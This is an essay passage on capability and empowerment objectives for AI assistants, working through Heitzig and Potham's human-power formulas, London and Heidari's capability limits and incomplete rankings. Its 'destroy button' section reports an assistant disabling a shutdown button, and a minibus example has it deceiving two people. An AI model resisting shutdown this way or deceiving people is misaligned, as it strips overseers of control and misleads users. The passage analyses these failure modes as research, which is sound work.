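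Using an option can also mean losing it. If Mira spends her savings on the campaign to save the library, she will have fewer options afterwards, and an assistant that maximised her future empowerment would have a reason to discourage her. Salge and colleagues note that zero empowerment is equivalent to death for the agent, so the same objective gives an assistant a strong reason to keep her alive and mobile. But people also want to commit to things, and most commitments rule out alternatives.

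Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that the measure does not account for the limits of human reasoning. The maximum covers every way in which a person could act, including plans she would never think of. With five possible moves and ten steps there are nearly ten million sequences, and nobody can consider more than a few of them. The measure also does not depend on whether she knows what her actions do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a 2022 observation by Siddharth Reddy, Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan that randomly swapping the keys of an interface leaves the information between commands and results unchanged. If somebody mislabelled all the buttons on Mira's device, her empowerment would not change, although she would keep getting the wrong thing.

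Designers could account for her mistakes by measuring empowerment from the button she means to press to the result she gets. Suppose she presses the wrong one of Gadgets' four buttons one time in ten, with each wrong button equally likely. Gadgets then gives her 1.37 bits instead of 2. That is less than Enable's 1.58, assuming she makes no mistakes with Enable, so modelling her errors would reverse the choice between the two. But the system would then need at least a model of how she would act on each intention she might have. Heitzig and Potham build their measure on a model of that kind, starting from the goals a person might have.

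## An AI objective built on people's power to reach many goals

An assistant that maximises empowerment in bits gives a person more influence over the world, even if that influence gets her nothing she could want. Heitzig and Potham's objective, which they say the capability approach inspired, instead rewards an assistant for increasing how many different goals people could reach and how reliably. The assistant uses a broad set of goals that a person might have, a model of how the world responds to actions, and a model of how she would act if she had each goal. It is not given anyone's actual goals and does not infer them. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, had tried an earlier version in a small simulation.

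The objective has five levels, from one person's chance of reaching one goal up to the assistant's choice of action. At most levels Heitzig and Potham state conditions that a measure should meet and then work out which formulas meet them, as Pattanaik and Xu did for counting options.

### From one goal to a person's power

A goal is a set of states of the world, and a person reaches it when the world enters one of them. If Mira's goal is to be at the library, every state in which she is there counts, whatever the weather. Her capability for goal $g$ in state $s$ is

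$$C_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g, \\ \gamma \, \mathbb{E}[C_g(s')] & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $s'$ is the next state, and $C_g$ is zero if everything ends before she gets there. The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so a goal that takes longer counts for a little less. Without discounting, $C_g$ is simply the probability that she reaches the goal, given how she would actually behave, mistakes included. The conditions at this level leave several formulas open, and Heitzig and Potham say frankly that they took the simplest.

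A person's power combines her capabilities for all the goals she might have:

$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}.$$

The main conditions behind this formula are:

- Neutrality: only the chances of reaching the goals matter, not what the goals are.
- Unreachable goals: adding a goal that she cannot reach changes nothing.
- Reliability: her power rises if a goal she is likely to reach becomes likelier and a less likely one becomes less likely by the same amount.
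- Delay: delaying all goals equally doesn't change which of two situations gives her more power.
- Additivity: if two parts of her life don't affect each other, her power is the sum of her power in each.

With continuity and an independence condition, these leave only the formula above, with $\zeta$ greater than 1 and the unit still to choose.

Suppose Mira can reach any of four goals for certain. The sum is 4, so her power is 2 bits. If she has a 50% chance of reaching whichever goal she picks, and $\zeta = 2$, the sum is $4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 1$ and her power is 0 bits, the same as if a single goal came about whatever she did. If each goal comes about a quarter of the time regardless of her actions, her power is $-2$ bits. Heitzig and Potham favour $\zeta = 2$ partly because it puts complete control and pure chance equally far from zero.

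For someone who makes no mistakes, the sum inside the logarithm has the same form as Kreps's formula for flexibility. Each goal takes the place of a possible future preference, and all of these preferences are equally likely.

### Power across people, over time and under risk

The next level combines the power of different people, $I_1, \ldots, I_n$, into one aggregate:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}.$$

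The conditions include treating people alike and preferring a transfer of power from a stronger person to a weaker one. With $\xi = 1$, two people with 2 bits each give $P = -\log_2(\tfrac14 + \tfrac14) = 1$. If one has 4 bits and the other 0, the total is the same, but $P = -\log_2(\tfrac{1}{16} + 1) \approx -0.09$.

The formula is especially protective of a person's last choice. If Mira and Tom can each choose between two goals, the assistant will not take Mira's choice away, however many goals that would open up for Tom. With $\xi = 1$, this protection is guaranteed only when one other person would gain. If taking Mira's choice away lets each of two neighbours choose among more than four goals instead of two, the aggregate rises. A larger $\xi$ protects her when more people would gain, up to $2^\xi - 1$ of them. Heitzig and Potham connect this protection with the idea of minimum rights,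 but it is weaker than a right because, for any fixed $\xi$, a large enough group can outweigh her.

The aggregate also falls whenever another person with finite power joins the population. One person with 2 bits of power gives an aggregate of 2, and two such people give 1. This doesn't affect choices when the population is fixed, but an assistant that could influence the population's size would have a reason to prefer fewer people. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics to arise in very large settings.

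Long-term power then combines the aggregates at different times and under uncertainty:

$$L = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_{u \ge t} \gamma_r^{\,u-t} \, 2^{-\eta P_u}\right)^{\rho}\right].$$

Here $t$ is the present, $P_u$ is the aggregate at time $u$, and $\gamma_r$ is the assistant's own discount factor. The parameter $\eta$ represents a preference for power that stays steady over time, and $\rho$ a preference for certainty. With both set to 1 and no discounting, an aggregate of 2 at each of two moments gives $L = 1$, while 1 followed by 3 gives 0.68. At a single moment, a certain aggregate of 2 gives $L = 2$, while an even chance of 1 or 3 gives 1.68. The conditions would equally allow a risk-seeking or risk-neutral assistant, but Heitzig and Potham choose a cautious one because they want that behaviour.

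At the last level the assistant picks actions at random but favours those that lead to more long-term power. An action's probability is proportional to $2^{\beta_r Q}$, where $Q$ is the long-term power that follows it, in bits, and $\beta_r$ sets how strong this preference is. With $\beta_r = 5$, an action that leads to one more bit of power is 32 times as likely. Heitzig and Potham use this rule, called soft maximisation, because the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and a system that pushed the measure as high as possible might drive those aspects to bad levels. The drawback, as the 2025 paper notes, is that an assistant with a switch that could destroy the world would have some chance of using it.

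### Menus, confirmations and commitments

Several kinds of helpful behaviour follow from the formulas, mostly because the measure depends on how well people actually choose. Suppose an assistant can offer Mira any number $k$ of options, each of which achieves a different goal. She is Boltzmann-rational, like the raters in RLHF, so the more options there are, the more often she picks the wrong one. Her power is largest when

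$$k \approx \frac{e^{\beta} - 1}{\zeta - 1}.$$

With $\beta = 3$, the right option is about 20 times as likely as any particular wrong one, and with $\zeta = 2$ the best menu has about 19 options and gives her 2.4 bits. A menu of 100 gives her only 1.5 bits, slightly less than a menu of four. An assistant that maximised empowerment in bits would instead offer as many options as it could.

Even with the best menu, which has 19 options, Mira gets what she wanted only about 53% of the time. Raising $\zeta$ to 3 cuts the menu to nine or ten options and increases her success rate to about 70%. Someone has to choose $\zeta$, and that choice determines how often Mira ends up with the wrong thing.

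The assistant will also sometimes ask for confirmation. Suppose Mira gives the wrong command one time in ten. If the assistant obeys at once, she gets what she wanted 90% of the time. If it asks her to confirm, and starts again whenever her two answers differ, this eventually rises to almost 99%. A second confirmation would remove most of the remaining errors but take longer. With a discount factor of 0.99, Heitzig and Potham find that asking once is best. In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper, the assistant asked twice in the same situation because the calculation did not discount the time taken by the first round. The assistant always obeys in the end, since a command it never carried out would give her no power. If she makes very many mistakes, it asks less often, because she would keep failing to confirm correct commands.

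The 2025 paper gives a small example of why the assistant would make commitments. The assistant will do one of two tasks, and Mira chooses by pressing one of two unlabelled buttons. She can only guess which button leads to which task, so she gets what she wants half the time and her power is $-1$ bit. If the assistant did one of the tasks without waiting for her, her power would be 0 bits. If it labelled the buttons and bound itself to the labels, her power would be 1 bit, provided she pressed the button she meant to. Labels don't change empowerment, so the new measure is clearly better on this point.

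Heitzig and Potham prove more generally that, with one fully rational person, the assistant never does worse by committing to the plan it would have followed anyway, because she can then take that plan into account in her own. In practice, the assistant could seldom explain a complicated plan in full.

### The destroy button and other concessions

Heitzig and Potham also list behaviour that people might not want. In the clearest case, Mira has one button that pauses the assistant and another that destroys it, and the assistant can disable either. A working button adds to what Mira can do, because pausing or destroying the assistant may be among her goals. But pressing it takes away the assistant's help, temporarily if she pauses it and permanently if she destroys it. For most parameter values, the assistant leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button.

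Suppose Mira can reach the equivalent of 100 goals with the assistant and 90 without it. Unless the assistant thinks she is very unlikely to destroy it, it leaves the pause button working only if it puts the chance that she will press that button at any moment below about 1 in 11. Otherwise it disables both the pause button and the destroy button. The 2025 paper gives figures for the destroy button, assuming a 1% chance of a pause at each step. If the chance of destruction is also 1%, the assistant disables the destroy button however well Mira would manage alone. If the chance of destruction is 0.1%, the assistant leaves the button working only if she could still reach at least 92 of her 100 goals alone.

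Heitzig and Potham are not sure that it is undesirable for the assistant to refuse destruction, since it does so only when refusing increases human power as they measure it. This assumes that the measure and the assistant's model of the world are right. People would have most reason to destroy an assistant whose model had gone wrong, and that assistant would use the same faulty model to decide whether the button should work. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the assistant assume that it may one day break down or start to work against people. That might give it a reason to keep the button, but the assumption does not follow from the objective and would have to be added to it.

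Another concession concerns what people believe about one another. To adapt an example from the 2025 paper, suppose Mira and Tom both need the minibus, and each can insist on a time or offer to share. Their chances of getting the trip they need are:

| | Mira's chance | Tom's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both insist | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Mira insists, Tom offers to share | 1 | 1/3 |
| Mira offers to share, Tom insists | 1/3 | 1 |
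| Both offer to share | 3/4 | 3/4 |

If each has correct beliefs about the other, one insists and the other gives way. With $\zeta = 2$ and $\xi = 1$, the aggregate is then about $-3.3$. The assistant instead deceives them both by convincing each that the other will insist, because both then offer to share and the aggregate rises to about $-1.8$.

One can defend the lie because it gives the worse-off person a much better chance. But people who later found out would have less reason to believe the assistant, and the example ends before that could matter. Heitzig and Potham propose a penalty for leaving people with false beliefs about each other's behaviour. The penalty seems necessary, and it adds honesty, a value that the objective does not contain.

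The assistant can be paternalistic too. In an example from the 2025 paper, it must decide whether to give someone a pill that would put her in a permanent coma. Having the pill slightly increases her power because it lets her reach one more goal. If she could otherwise reach about 100 goals and the assistant cares about the long run, it gives her the pill only if the chance that she takes it is below roughly one in a million at each moment. Few people would object to withholding a coma pill, but the same calculation, like one based on empowerment, discourages any choice that closes off many others, whether or not she has thought it through.

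Heitzig and Potham also concede that the assistant can leave power unequally distributed. It normally splits money equally, unless power grows at a sharply increasing rate as a person gets more money. For example, if a person's power in bits equals the square of their share of the money, and $\xi = 1$, the assistant gives all the money to one person, despite its aversion to inequality. It might also gain more power than the people it helps, for instance by doing research whose results only it can understand. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this is a problem as long as people also gain.

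### The locked door

The experiment in the 2025 paper tests a much simpler situation. A person in a small grid wants to reach a particular square but is behind a locked door she cannot open. The assistant does not know which square she wants, so it treats every open square as a possible goal.

It first learned a model of how the person would move for each possible goal, by trial and error in the simulation. It then learned which of its own actions gave her more long-term power. The parameters were $\zeta = 2$, $\xi = 1$, $\eta = 1.1$ and $\beta_r = 5$. Heitzig and Potham trained it five times from different random starting points. In all five runs it fetched the key, unlocked the door and then moved out of the way so she could get through.

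Nobody had rewarded the assistant for fetching keys or stepping aside, so the result shows that the objective can produce a sequence of helpful steps. But it is weak evidence for this objective over others. Heitzig and Potham did not compare it with any other method, and an assistant that maximised empowerment in bits would probably have opened the door too, since that adds squares the person can reach. The grid also had only one person and gave the assistant no way to deceive or outlive her, so it left out the situations in which the formulas predict trouble. The 2026 paper has no experiment, leaves larger tests to a later paper, and calls for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach.

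### How finely the goals are divided

Heitzig and Potham describe their approach as goal-agnostic. They think it is hard to compile a list of fundamental capabilities, and they wanted a measure that depends on the structure of the world and not on what its states mean to people. The neutrality condition gives every goal the same weight, but it doesn't determine which goals are in the set.

The example of Mira's three assistants shows how much the choice of goals matters. Assume that she makes no mistakes and always gets the combination of outings and reading she chooses. One set of goals contains each exact combination, such as (2,3). Another contains eight goals, one for each minimum level of outings or reading, such as "at least level 2 of outings".

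| Assistant | Exact combinations | Minimum levels |
|---|---|---|
| Serve | 1 goal, 0 bits | 7 goals, 2.81 bits |
| Enable | 3 goals, 1.58 bits | 8 goals, 3 bits |
| Gadgets | 4 goals, 2 bits | 4 goals, 2 bits |

When the goals are exact combinations, the measure reproduces the counting rule and ranks Gadgets first, but when they are minimum levels, it ranks Gadgets last. The second ranking looks far more sensible, but only because using minimum levels builds in the judgement that more outings and more reading are better. A neutral designer would also have to include goals such as "at most level 1 of outings". Gadgets would then beat Serve again, by 12 goals to 10, while Enable would have 14.

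Even when designers agree on the kind of goal, the result depends on how finely they divide the states. Suppose Mira can have either a walking frame or an audio player. The frame lets her reach the library or the market for certain. The player lets her hear a novel for certain, and nine times in ten it plays the news when she wants it. With $\zeta = 2$, the sum for the frame is $1 + 1 = 2$, which gives 1 bit. The sum for the player is $1 + 0.81 = 1.81$, which gives 0.86 bits, so the assistant favours the frame.

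If the goal of hearing a novel is split into hearing a crime novel and hearing a romance, the player can do either for certain, so its sum rises to 2.81, or 1.49 bits. The assistant then favours the player, although nothing has changed in Mira's life or in what either device can do.

Splitting a goal can also lower a person's power. Suppose the designers divide "at the library" into "at the library on a dry day" and "at the library on a wet day", and each kind of day is equally likely when she goes. Each new goal then has a capability of one half, and together they add $\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 = \tfrac12$ to the sum, where the undivided goal added 1. A more detailed model therefore favours activities whose details a person controls over those whose details depend on chance. Going out depends on the weather much more than listening to a novel does.

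Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that goals with many more variations than others can distort the measure, and that someone could exploit this. A company that sold audio players could list every novel in its catalogue as a separate goal. Heitzig and Potham suggest treating every state in the world model as a goal instead of choosing goals by hand. This prevents a designer from padding the list directly, but a more detailed model has more states and therefore more goals. They had rejected a similar idea in the 2025 paper because such goals cause problems when someone refines the model.

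If designers split every goal into the same number of equally reachable parts, everyone's power rises by the same amount and no ranking changes. Uneven detail can change rankings, though, and we should expect it. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive possible goals from what language models have learned about people and the world. Such a model would probably make finer distinctions about things that people write about a lot, so it might well treat Mira's walks to the market as a single goal while listing thousands of goals involving novels.

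The other remedy is to weight the goals, so that splitting a goal divides its weight between the parts. The crime novel and the romance together then count for as much as the undivided novel did, and the assistant favours the frame again. The 2025 paper considers weighting each goal by how plausible it is, and the 2026 paper suggests a set of probabilities that the assistant updates as it learns what a person wants.

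Choosing the weights then has the same role as choosing $w$ had for outings and reading. If the assistant learns the weights from Mira's behaviour, it is again inferring her preferences, which Heitzig and Potham set out to avoid because people's goals change and are hard to identify.

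## Minimum capabilities as limits on what an AI system may do

An assistant that adds up goals needs weights because a gain in one goal can make up for a loss in another. A designer could instead use capabilities to set limits. The assistant would pursue some other aim, such as carrying out Mira's requests, but would never reduce certain of her capabilities below a minimum level.

Suppose an assistant can offer Mira either outings at level 3 with no reading, (3,0), or both at level 1, (1,1). If it maximises the sum of the two levels, it will offer (3,0). A minimum of level 1 for each rules out (3,0), however much the extra outings are worth to her.

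Nussbaum's thresholds suit this second use because a surplus in one of her central capabilities can't make up for a shortfall in another. They can't serve as a quantity to maximise, because she leaves open what justice requires above them. The assistant's aim has to come from something else, such as Mira's requests.

Gabriel gives a similar role to people's objective interests, which he describes partly in terms of capabilities. He says that not acting against human interests is, along with safety, a rough boundary condition on the acceptable use of AI. He finds interests incomplete as a target partly because serving them can be wrong, as when a society punishes an innocent scapegoat to avert a riot. He prefers moral principles, partly because they can combine a person's own directions with fixed constraints, as in Mill's view that people may act as they wish unless they harm others.

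### London and Heidari's model

A formal version of capability limits comes from London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*. They start with Sen's capability set, which they call a person's freedom, $Q$. For each life $b$ in the set, $r(b)$ lists how much access it gives the person to each fundamental capability, and $\theta$ lists the minimum levels. The person's real freedom is the part of $Q$ that reaches every minimum:

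$$Q^* = \{\, b \in Q : r(b) \ge \theta \,\}.$$

London and Heidari also represent the person's considered life plan by a function $v$, which gives each life a separate score for each of the person's goals. Using a single number would mean assuming that every part of a life fits on one scale and that it is acceptable in principle to trade any part for any other. They keep $v$ separate from everyday preferences, which may reflect a passing desire.

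The set $M$ contains the available lives that no other available life dominates on these goals.

Suppose Mira can choose any of her three assistants. The minimum is level 2 for both outings and reading, which are also her two goals, and she has no settled view of how to trade one for the other. Her real freedom contains Serve's (2,3) and Enable's (2,2). Her set $M$ contains (2,3) and Enable's (3,1), which is below the minimum for reading. London and Heidari allow for this because people sometimes value a life that takes them below a threshold, such as one with very long working hours. They think respect for people limits how far society may force them to live above every threshold when they could choose to.

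An action by another person or an AI system that changes someone's options is permissible only if it meets two conditions:

- It leaves the person at least one life that reaches every threshold.
- For every life in $M$, it leaves the person a life that does at least as well on all of her goals.

A company could withdraw Gadgets without breaking either condition. If it withdrew Serve, Mira would still have (2,2), which meets the first condition, but she would have nothing as good as (2,3), which breaks the second. Withdrawing Enable would also break the second, because she would have nothing as good as (3,1). So a designer who is sure that Serve or Enable is better for Mira still may not withdraw the other. This leaves the choice with Mira, and the designer doesn't need to know how she should weigh outings against reading.

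The second condition's protection depends on her values, though. If she has settled on a weight of 0.4 for outings, only Serve's life is in $M$, and the company may withdraw Enable, even if she came to that weight through a year of Serve's influence. London and Heidari require the life plan to be well informed, which helps, but they treat it as fixed and leave changes in values to later work. The first condition doesn't depend on her values, but a single life above the thresholds is enough to meet it.

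For an interaction to be a real benefit, London and Heidari ask for more. Either of two improvements is enough:

- It improves the person's real freedom, most importantly by lifting her above a threshold she could not reach before.
- It improves her best available lives, so that she can match all of them and do better than at least one.

Adding Gadgets to Serve gives Mira four more combinations but does neither, so the model avoids the counting rule's mistake. An assistant that offered (3,3) would do both. London and Heidari use the example of a smart speaker that plays music without a phone. They call this a weak benefit for many users because it is convenient but does nothing for their life plans.

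### A monitoring device in four versions

London and Heidari's running example of what can go wrong is an older adult whose relative wants to monitor her. Suppose Mira's nephew Leo worries about her safety. The same kind of device could enter her life in four ways:

- Assistance: Mira has stopped walking to the library because she is afraid of falling with nobody near. She chooses a device that calls Leo if she falls, and starts walking there again.
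- Unjustified paternalism: Leo installs a system that reports all her movements to him. He does it for her safety, but she cares more about privacy, and he could have asked her.
- Coercion: Leo says he will stop doing her shopping unless she accepts the system.
- Deception: Leo tells her that the device only detects falls, when it also records who visits her.

In the last three versions, Mira can no longer see a friend in private. If she values that and has nothing to replace it, all three break the second condition, though Leo gets his way differently in each, by ignoring her values, threatening her, or controlling what she knows. If he wanted to sell the recordings, London and Heidari would call it exploitation, because the aim would be material gain for someone other than Mira.

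The deception case shows an advantage of the condition over training on approval. Mira might rate the device highly because she believes her visits are still private, but the condition depends on what she can actually do.

Paternalism can also be justified. London and Heidari adapt an example from the philosopher Alan Goldman in which a distracted man steps onto the wrong train and his friend pulls him off. They consider this justified only if the friend knows what the man would choose given his own values, the man is missing a relevant fact, the friend has no way to tell him, and the means are proportionate. Injuring the man or stopping the whole train would be disproportionate.

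A designer who gave Mira Enable against her wishes would fail the third requirement, because there is plenty of time to tell her about Enable or let her try it. An AI system would also often fail the first requirement, since London and Heidari expect mistakes about other people's values to be common. The more convincing cases are restrictions that people set up for themselves, such as software that disconnects scam calls.

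### Judging a system and programming it

London and Heidari want their model to give AI developers and ethicists a shared vocabulary. They warn against turning it into software that checks compliance automatically, saying that this is not its current purpose and that they expect serious ethical and technical problems.

The warning matters because people can use capabilities to judge an AI system without giving the system a capability objective. Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, distinguishes work that assesses AI against existing moral commitments, work that builds such commitments into a system's design, and work on how AI and social practices shape each other. He places London and Heidari in the design group. That seems to fit their hope of influencing designers from the start of a project, but it makes their model sound more like an engineering specification than they intend.

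In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, Ratti and Graves (2025) propose judging AI tools by their effects on Nussbaum's central capabilities, with particular attention to conversion factors.

Ratti illustrates the method with a widely used health-risk algorithm that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019. The algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients because it used spending on care to estimate need. Spending is a reasonable guide to need only among people who can get care, which depends on things such as insurance, a stable income and a nearby clinic. The developers had in effect assumed that everyone had these. An evaluator can find this fault without deciding how much health matters compared with anything else.

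The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) applied the capability approach to AI on a larger scale in its 2025 Human Development Report, *A matter of choice*. Pedro Conceição and his team ask which choices would make AI work for people, and argue that its effects will depend on decisions about design, development and deployment. In their survey of 21 countries, about a fifth of respondents already used AI for education, health or work. Outside the most developed group of countries, about two-thirds expected to do so within a year. Older people were more likely than younger people to expect AI to reduce their control over their lives.

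The relocation claim is less of a problem for this kind of judgement, because evaluators can listen to the people affected, disagree with one another and revise their conclusions, while an objective has to contain some answer before the system acts. But an evaluation may come too late for people the system has already harmed, which is a reason to build at least some limits into the system.

Such limits are difficult to build into an AI system. Gabriel points out that reinforcement learning has the same structure as moral theories on which people should maximise something, so it may be hard to guarantee that a system trained this way respects rights. He thought the most promising remedy was constrained optimisation, in which the system maximises its reward within set limits. But the designer must specify the limits completely in advance, and the system tends to keep to them only approximately.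 He also mentions a "quantilizer", which treats a top tier of good outcomes as equally good and so has less incentive to pursue an extreme one.

Gabriel was writing in 2020, and developers now also give models written rules. Users cannot remove OpenAI's rule against encouraging emotional reliance, but the rule limits the model's behavior and doesn't guarantee that users keep any particular capability.

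### Who sets the thresholds

London and Heidari base the thresholds on an interest they think everyone has in being able to form, pursue and revise a life plan, whatever kind of life they want. This narrows the disagreement, since people with very different plans can agree that being unable to leave the house makes most plans impossible. But it doesn't settle whether Mira needs level 1 or level 2 of outings. Ratti and Graves remark that Nussbaum's threshold is unclear.

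A mistake in a threshold may do less damage than a mistake in a weight, because a threshold only requires that a certain life be available. If Mira's town sets the minimum for reading at 2 and she would rather have Enable's (3,1), she can choose it. But the level still matters, because providing the required option costs money that the town could have spent on something she wants more. A legislature has a better claim than a company to set the level, because citizens can vote legislators out.

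London and Heidari make the thresholds depend on a person's characteristics but not on her resources or her society, so someone in a poor country is entitled to the same minimum as someone in a rich one. They let the minimum vary because some disabilities are so profound that a person could not reach the usual level. This exception is sensible, but a careless designer could misuse it. Suppose Serve drives Mira everywhere for a year and her legs weaken. If the threshold falls as she becomes able to do less, the system will report that she is still above it. Keeping the threshold she had before Serve arrived would prevent this, since London and Heidari count a change in her characteristics as one of the effects to judge.

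### Conflicting floors and small risks

Sometimes no available option meets every threshold. If the minimum is 2 for both outings and reading, and only (3,1) and (1,3) are available, Mira's real freedom is empty. The first condition doesn't cover this case. London and Heidari add that others must at least not reduce her access to basic capabilities any further. Read strictly, this forbids moving her between (3,1) and (1,3) in either direction, so it favours whichever she already has.

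Minimum capabilities are harder to apply as limits when people's claims conflict. Suppose an AI system schedules the town's accessible minibus, and Mira and Tom both depend on it to stay above the minimum for outings. If a breakdown leaves room for only one of them, at least one will fall below the minimum whatever the system does, even if it switches itself off. London and Heidari leave the ranking of several people's claims to a theory of justice.

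One reply is that the conflict shows that the town owes them a second minibus. On Nussbaum's view, even a generous supply of audiobooks wouldn't satisfy that obligation. That is a good reason to keep a floor even when nobody can meet it, but the system still has to decide who travels today. It could draw lots, ask the two of them, or refer the decision to an official, and the designers would have to choose among these procedures.

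Risk is another difficulty, because London and Heidari's model contains no probabilities. Suppose that each time Mira walks to the shops, she has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fall that would put her permanently below the minimum for bodily health. If the assistant may not take any risk of her falling below the minimum, it can never help her go out. Staying in is also unsafe, because her legs would weaken.

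The designer could permit risks below a certain limit, but the result depends on whether the limit applies to each walk or to a longer period. A limit of 1 in 1,000 per walk allows every walk. But if she goes out 250 times a year, her annual chance of such a fall is about 2.5%, and a limit of 1% a year would stop her after about 100 walks.

A defender can reply that London and Heidari judge an interaction by the options it leaves a person before she chooses, not by what happens afterwards. If Mira understands the dangers of a walk, the walk is one of her options, and an assistant that steadies her adds to those options. This reply is convincing for risks she accepts, but it doesn't help with risks the assistant imposes on her, such as a fault in the software that steadies her. Someone still has to decide how unreliable that software may be.

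### Whether the approach is consequentialist

Scholars disagree about whether the capability approach is a form of consequentialism, which judges actions or arrangements by their results. According to *On "Consequentialism" and the Capability Approach* (Qizilbash, 2021), the economist Kotaro Suzumura wrote in 2000 that Sen was still working within consequentialism, but said in his last paper on the subject that the capability approach had a non-consequentialist basis.

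Qizilbash traces much of the confusion to what people include in an outcome. If an outcome is only the final result, the capability approach is not consequentialist, because it also gives weight to having a choice. Sen prefers a broader description that includes how the result came about. For example, a candidate may want to win an election fairly, not just win it. With outcomes described this way, the approach is compatible with consequentialism, though it doesn't by itself determine which actions are right.

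Nussbaum calls her version of the capability approach a "cousin of consequentialism" because it judges a society by how people are doing. Qizilbash argues that it still lacks a maximising structure. If everyone in two societies is above the thresholds, her theory need not rank one society as better, even if everyone there can do more. Nussbaum also wants citizens with different moral and religious views to be able to accept her principles, and many of them don't believe the right choice is always the one that produces the most good.

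A theory that ranked outcomes only by people's capabilities and told us to choose the best could favor discrimination. Qizilbash adapts Sen's example of life expectancy. Without discrimination, a woman can expect to live 77 years and a man 71, while discrimination against her would give both 74. The total is 148 years either way, so someone who cares only about the total and its distribution must prefer discrimination, because it makes the two life expectancies equal. A rule against discriminating would forbid it despite the more equal result.

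An AI system might be able to lift two people above a threshold by pushing one other person below it. A system that minimised the number of people below the threshold would do this, but one that treated the threshold as a limit on its own actions would refuse, as London and Heidari's first condition requires. A consequentialist can object that if falling below the threshold is so bad, the system should prevent as much of it as possible. One answer is that a claim to a minimum would give a person little protection if it lapsed whenever two others could gain. Another is that the system's forecast of those gains may be wrong.

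Nussbaum accepts that almost any moral theory can take a consequentialist form if the description of outcomes includes everything the theory values. The designer could therefore tell the system to maximise the value of outcomes, and to count pushing Mira below the threshold itself as a very bad outcome. If that outcome is only finitely bad, benefits to enough neighbours will outweigh it. Making it infinitely bad avoids this, but the system will then refuse any action with the slightest chance of causing it, including helping her walk to the shops.

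## Why capability rankings are incomplete

Limits on what an AI system may do to Mira don't determine which of the permitted options it should offer her. Ranking those options by capabilities usually leaves some pairs unranked. If only outings and reading count, dominance puts Serve and Enable above Gadgets, but it doesn't rank Serve against Enable, because neither assistant can match the other's best combination in both outings and reading.

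A ranking is incomplete if, for some pair of options, neither is better and they are not equally good. Economists used such rankings long before anyone applied them to capabilities. In his 1985 lectures on the standard of living, Sen pointed out that the Pareto principle is a dominance ranking that treats each person's utility as a separate dimension. It leaves two policies unranked whenever one person prefers the first and someone else prefers the second.

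### Telling a gap from a tie

Suppose Serve adds a café stop to each trip, which raises its combination from (2,3) to (2.1,3). This new version, Serve Plus, is better than Serve. If Serve and Enable were equally good, Serve Plus would also be better than Enable, since anything better than one of two equally good options is better than the other. So if Serve Plus is not better than Enable, Serve and Enable are not equally good. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

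In a real tie, by contrast, a small improvement settles the ranking. With a weight of exactly two-thirds on outings, Serve and Enable both score 2.33, and the café stop puts Serve Plus ahead at 2.4.

The test doesn't rule out ignorance. If Mira holds two sealed sacks of rice and can't tell which is heavier, adding a spoonful to one won't help her tell, although one sack may well be heavier. The argument therefore requires that Serve Plus really is no better than Enable, not just that nobody can tell whether it is.

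*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out that incommensurability holds between options, not between objectives. A ranking therefore doesn't have a gap just because outings and reading are different kinds of thing. Apples and oranges always differ in kind, but a shopper may still prefer three apples and four oranges to one apple and seven oranges. Whether her ranking of those two baskets has a gap depends on her preferences.

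Developers usually train reward models on forced choices. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), raters must choose one of two alternatives and can't answer that the two are incomparable, which can make a fully rational person look less than rational. Suppose Mira, when forced to choose, picks at random between Enable and either version of Serve, but picks Serve Plus over Serve 95% of the time. No set of scores fits all three results, because the even splits require equal scores and the 95% requires a lead of about three points. If the developers collect equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting reward model scores Enable halfway between the two versions of Serve and predicts that she will choose Serve Plus over Serve only 79% of the time. The model thus ranks Enable above Serve, which she never did, and treats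 some of her consistent answers as mistakes.

### Sen's reasons for leaving gaps

*Capabilities and Human Dilemmas* (Bellanca and Biggeri, 2013) describes two reasons for incompleteness from Sen's *Inequality Reexamined* (1992). The fundamental reason is that judgements about complicated lives are ambiguous, so a complete ranking would be more precise than its subject allows. The pragmatic reason is that people can act on the parts of a ranking they have settled without waiting for the rest. For example, a town that is still arguing about Serve and Enable can stop paying for Gadgets.

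Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, makes a related distinction between assertive and tentative incompleteness. His example of the assertive kind is Ashraf, who learns that terrorists plan to destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and to kill a thousand people elsewhere. He can prevent only one. Sen thinks Ashraf may reason as far as anyone could and still conclude that neither choice is at least as good as the other. The gap in his ranking then results from his reasoning, not from giving up too soon. He may still rank many other pairs firmly, for example by judging it worse to lose all of Syria than to lose Nineveh.

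Incompleteness is tentative if more information or thought might remove it. For example, nobody knows yet how tired Enable's walks would make Mira after a month, but a trial would show this. If she still could not rank the two assistants after trying both and thinking it over, the incompleteness would look more like Ashraf's.

A tentative gap and a final one can feel the same to the person making the ranking. Someone who declares a gap final may have just stopped thinking, and Sen says explicitly that he isn't excusing laziness. It is safer to treat a gap as tentative while there is a practical way to learn more, as there is for Mira.

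### Parity, vagueness or a fact nobody knows

Philosophers disagree about what a gap in a ranking is. Ruth Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that "better", "worse" and "equally good" leave out a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par. Her examples include Mozart and Michelangelo, and careers in accounting and skydiving. She accepts the small-improvement argument that such pairs are not equally good, but thinks we can still compare them.

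Her reason is a chain of small steps, which we can adapt to Mira:

1. Serve's (2,3) is clearly better than (1,1), so the two are comparable.
2. Improve (1,1) by a tenth of a level of outings at a time, through (1.1,1) and (1.2,1), until it reaches (3,1).
3. A small change in a single respect cannot turn something comparable with Serve into something that isn't.
4. So (3,1) is comparable with Serve. If it is not better, worse or equal, it must be on a par.

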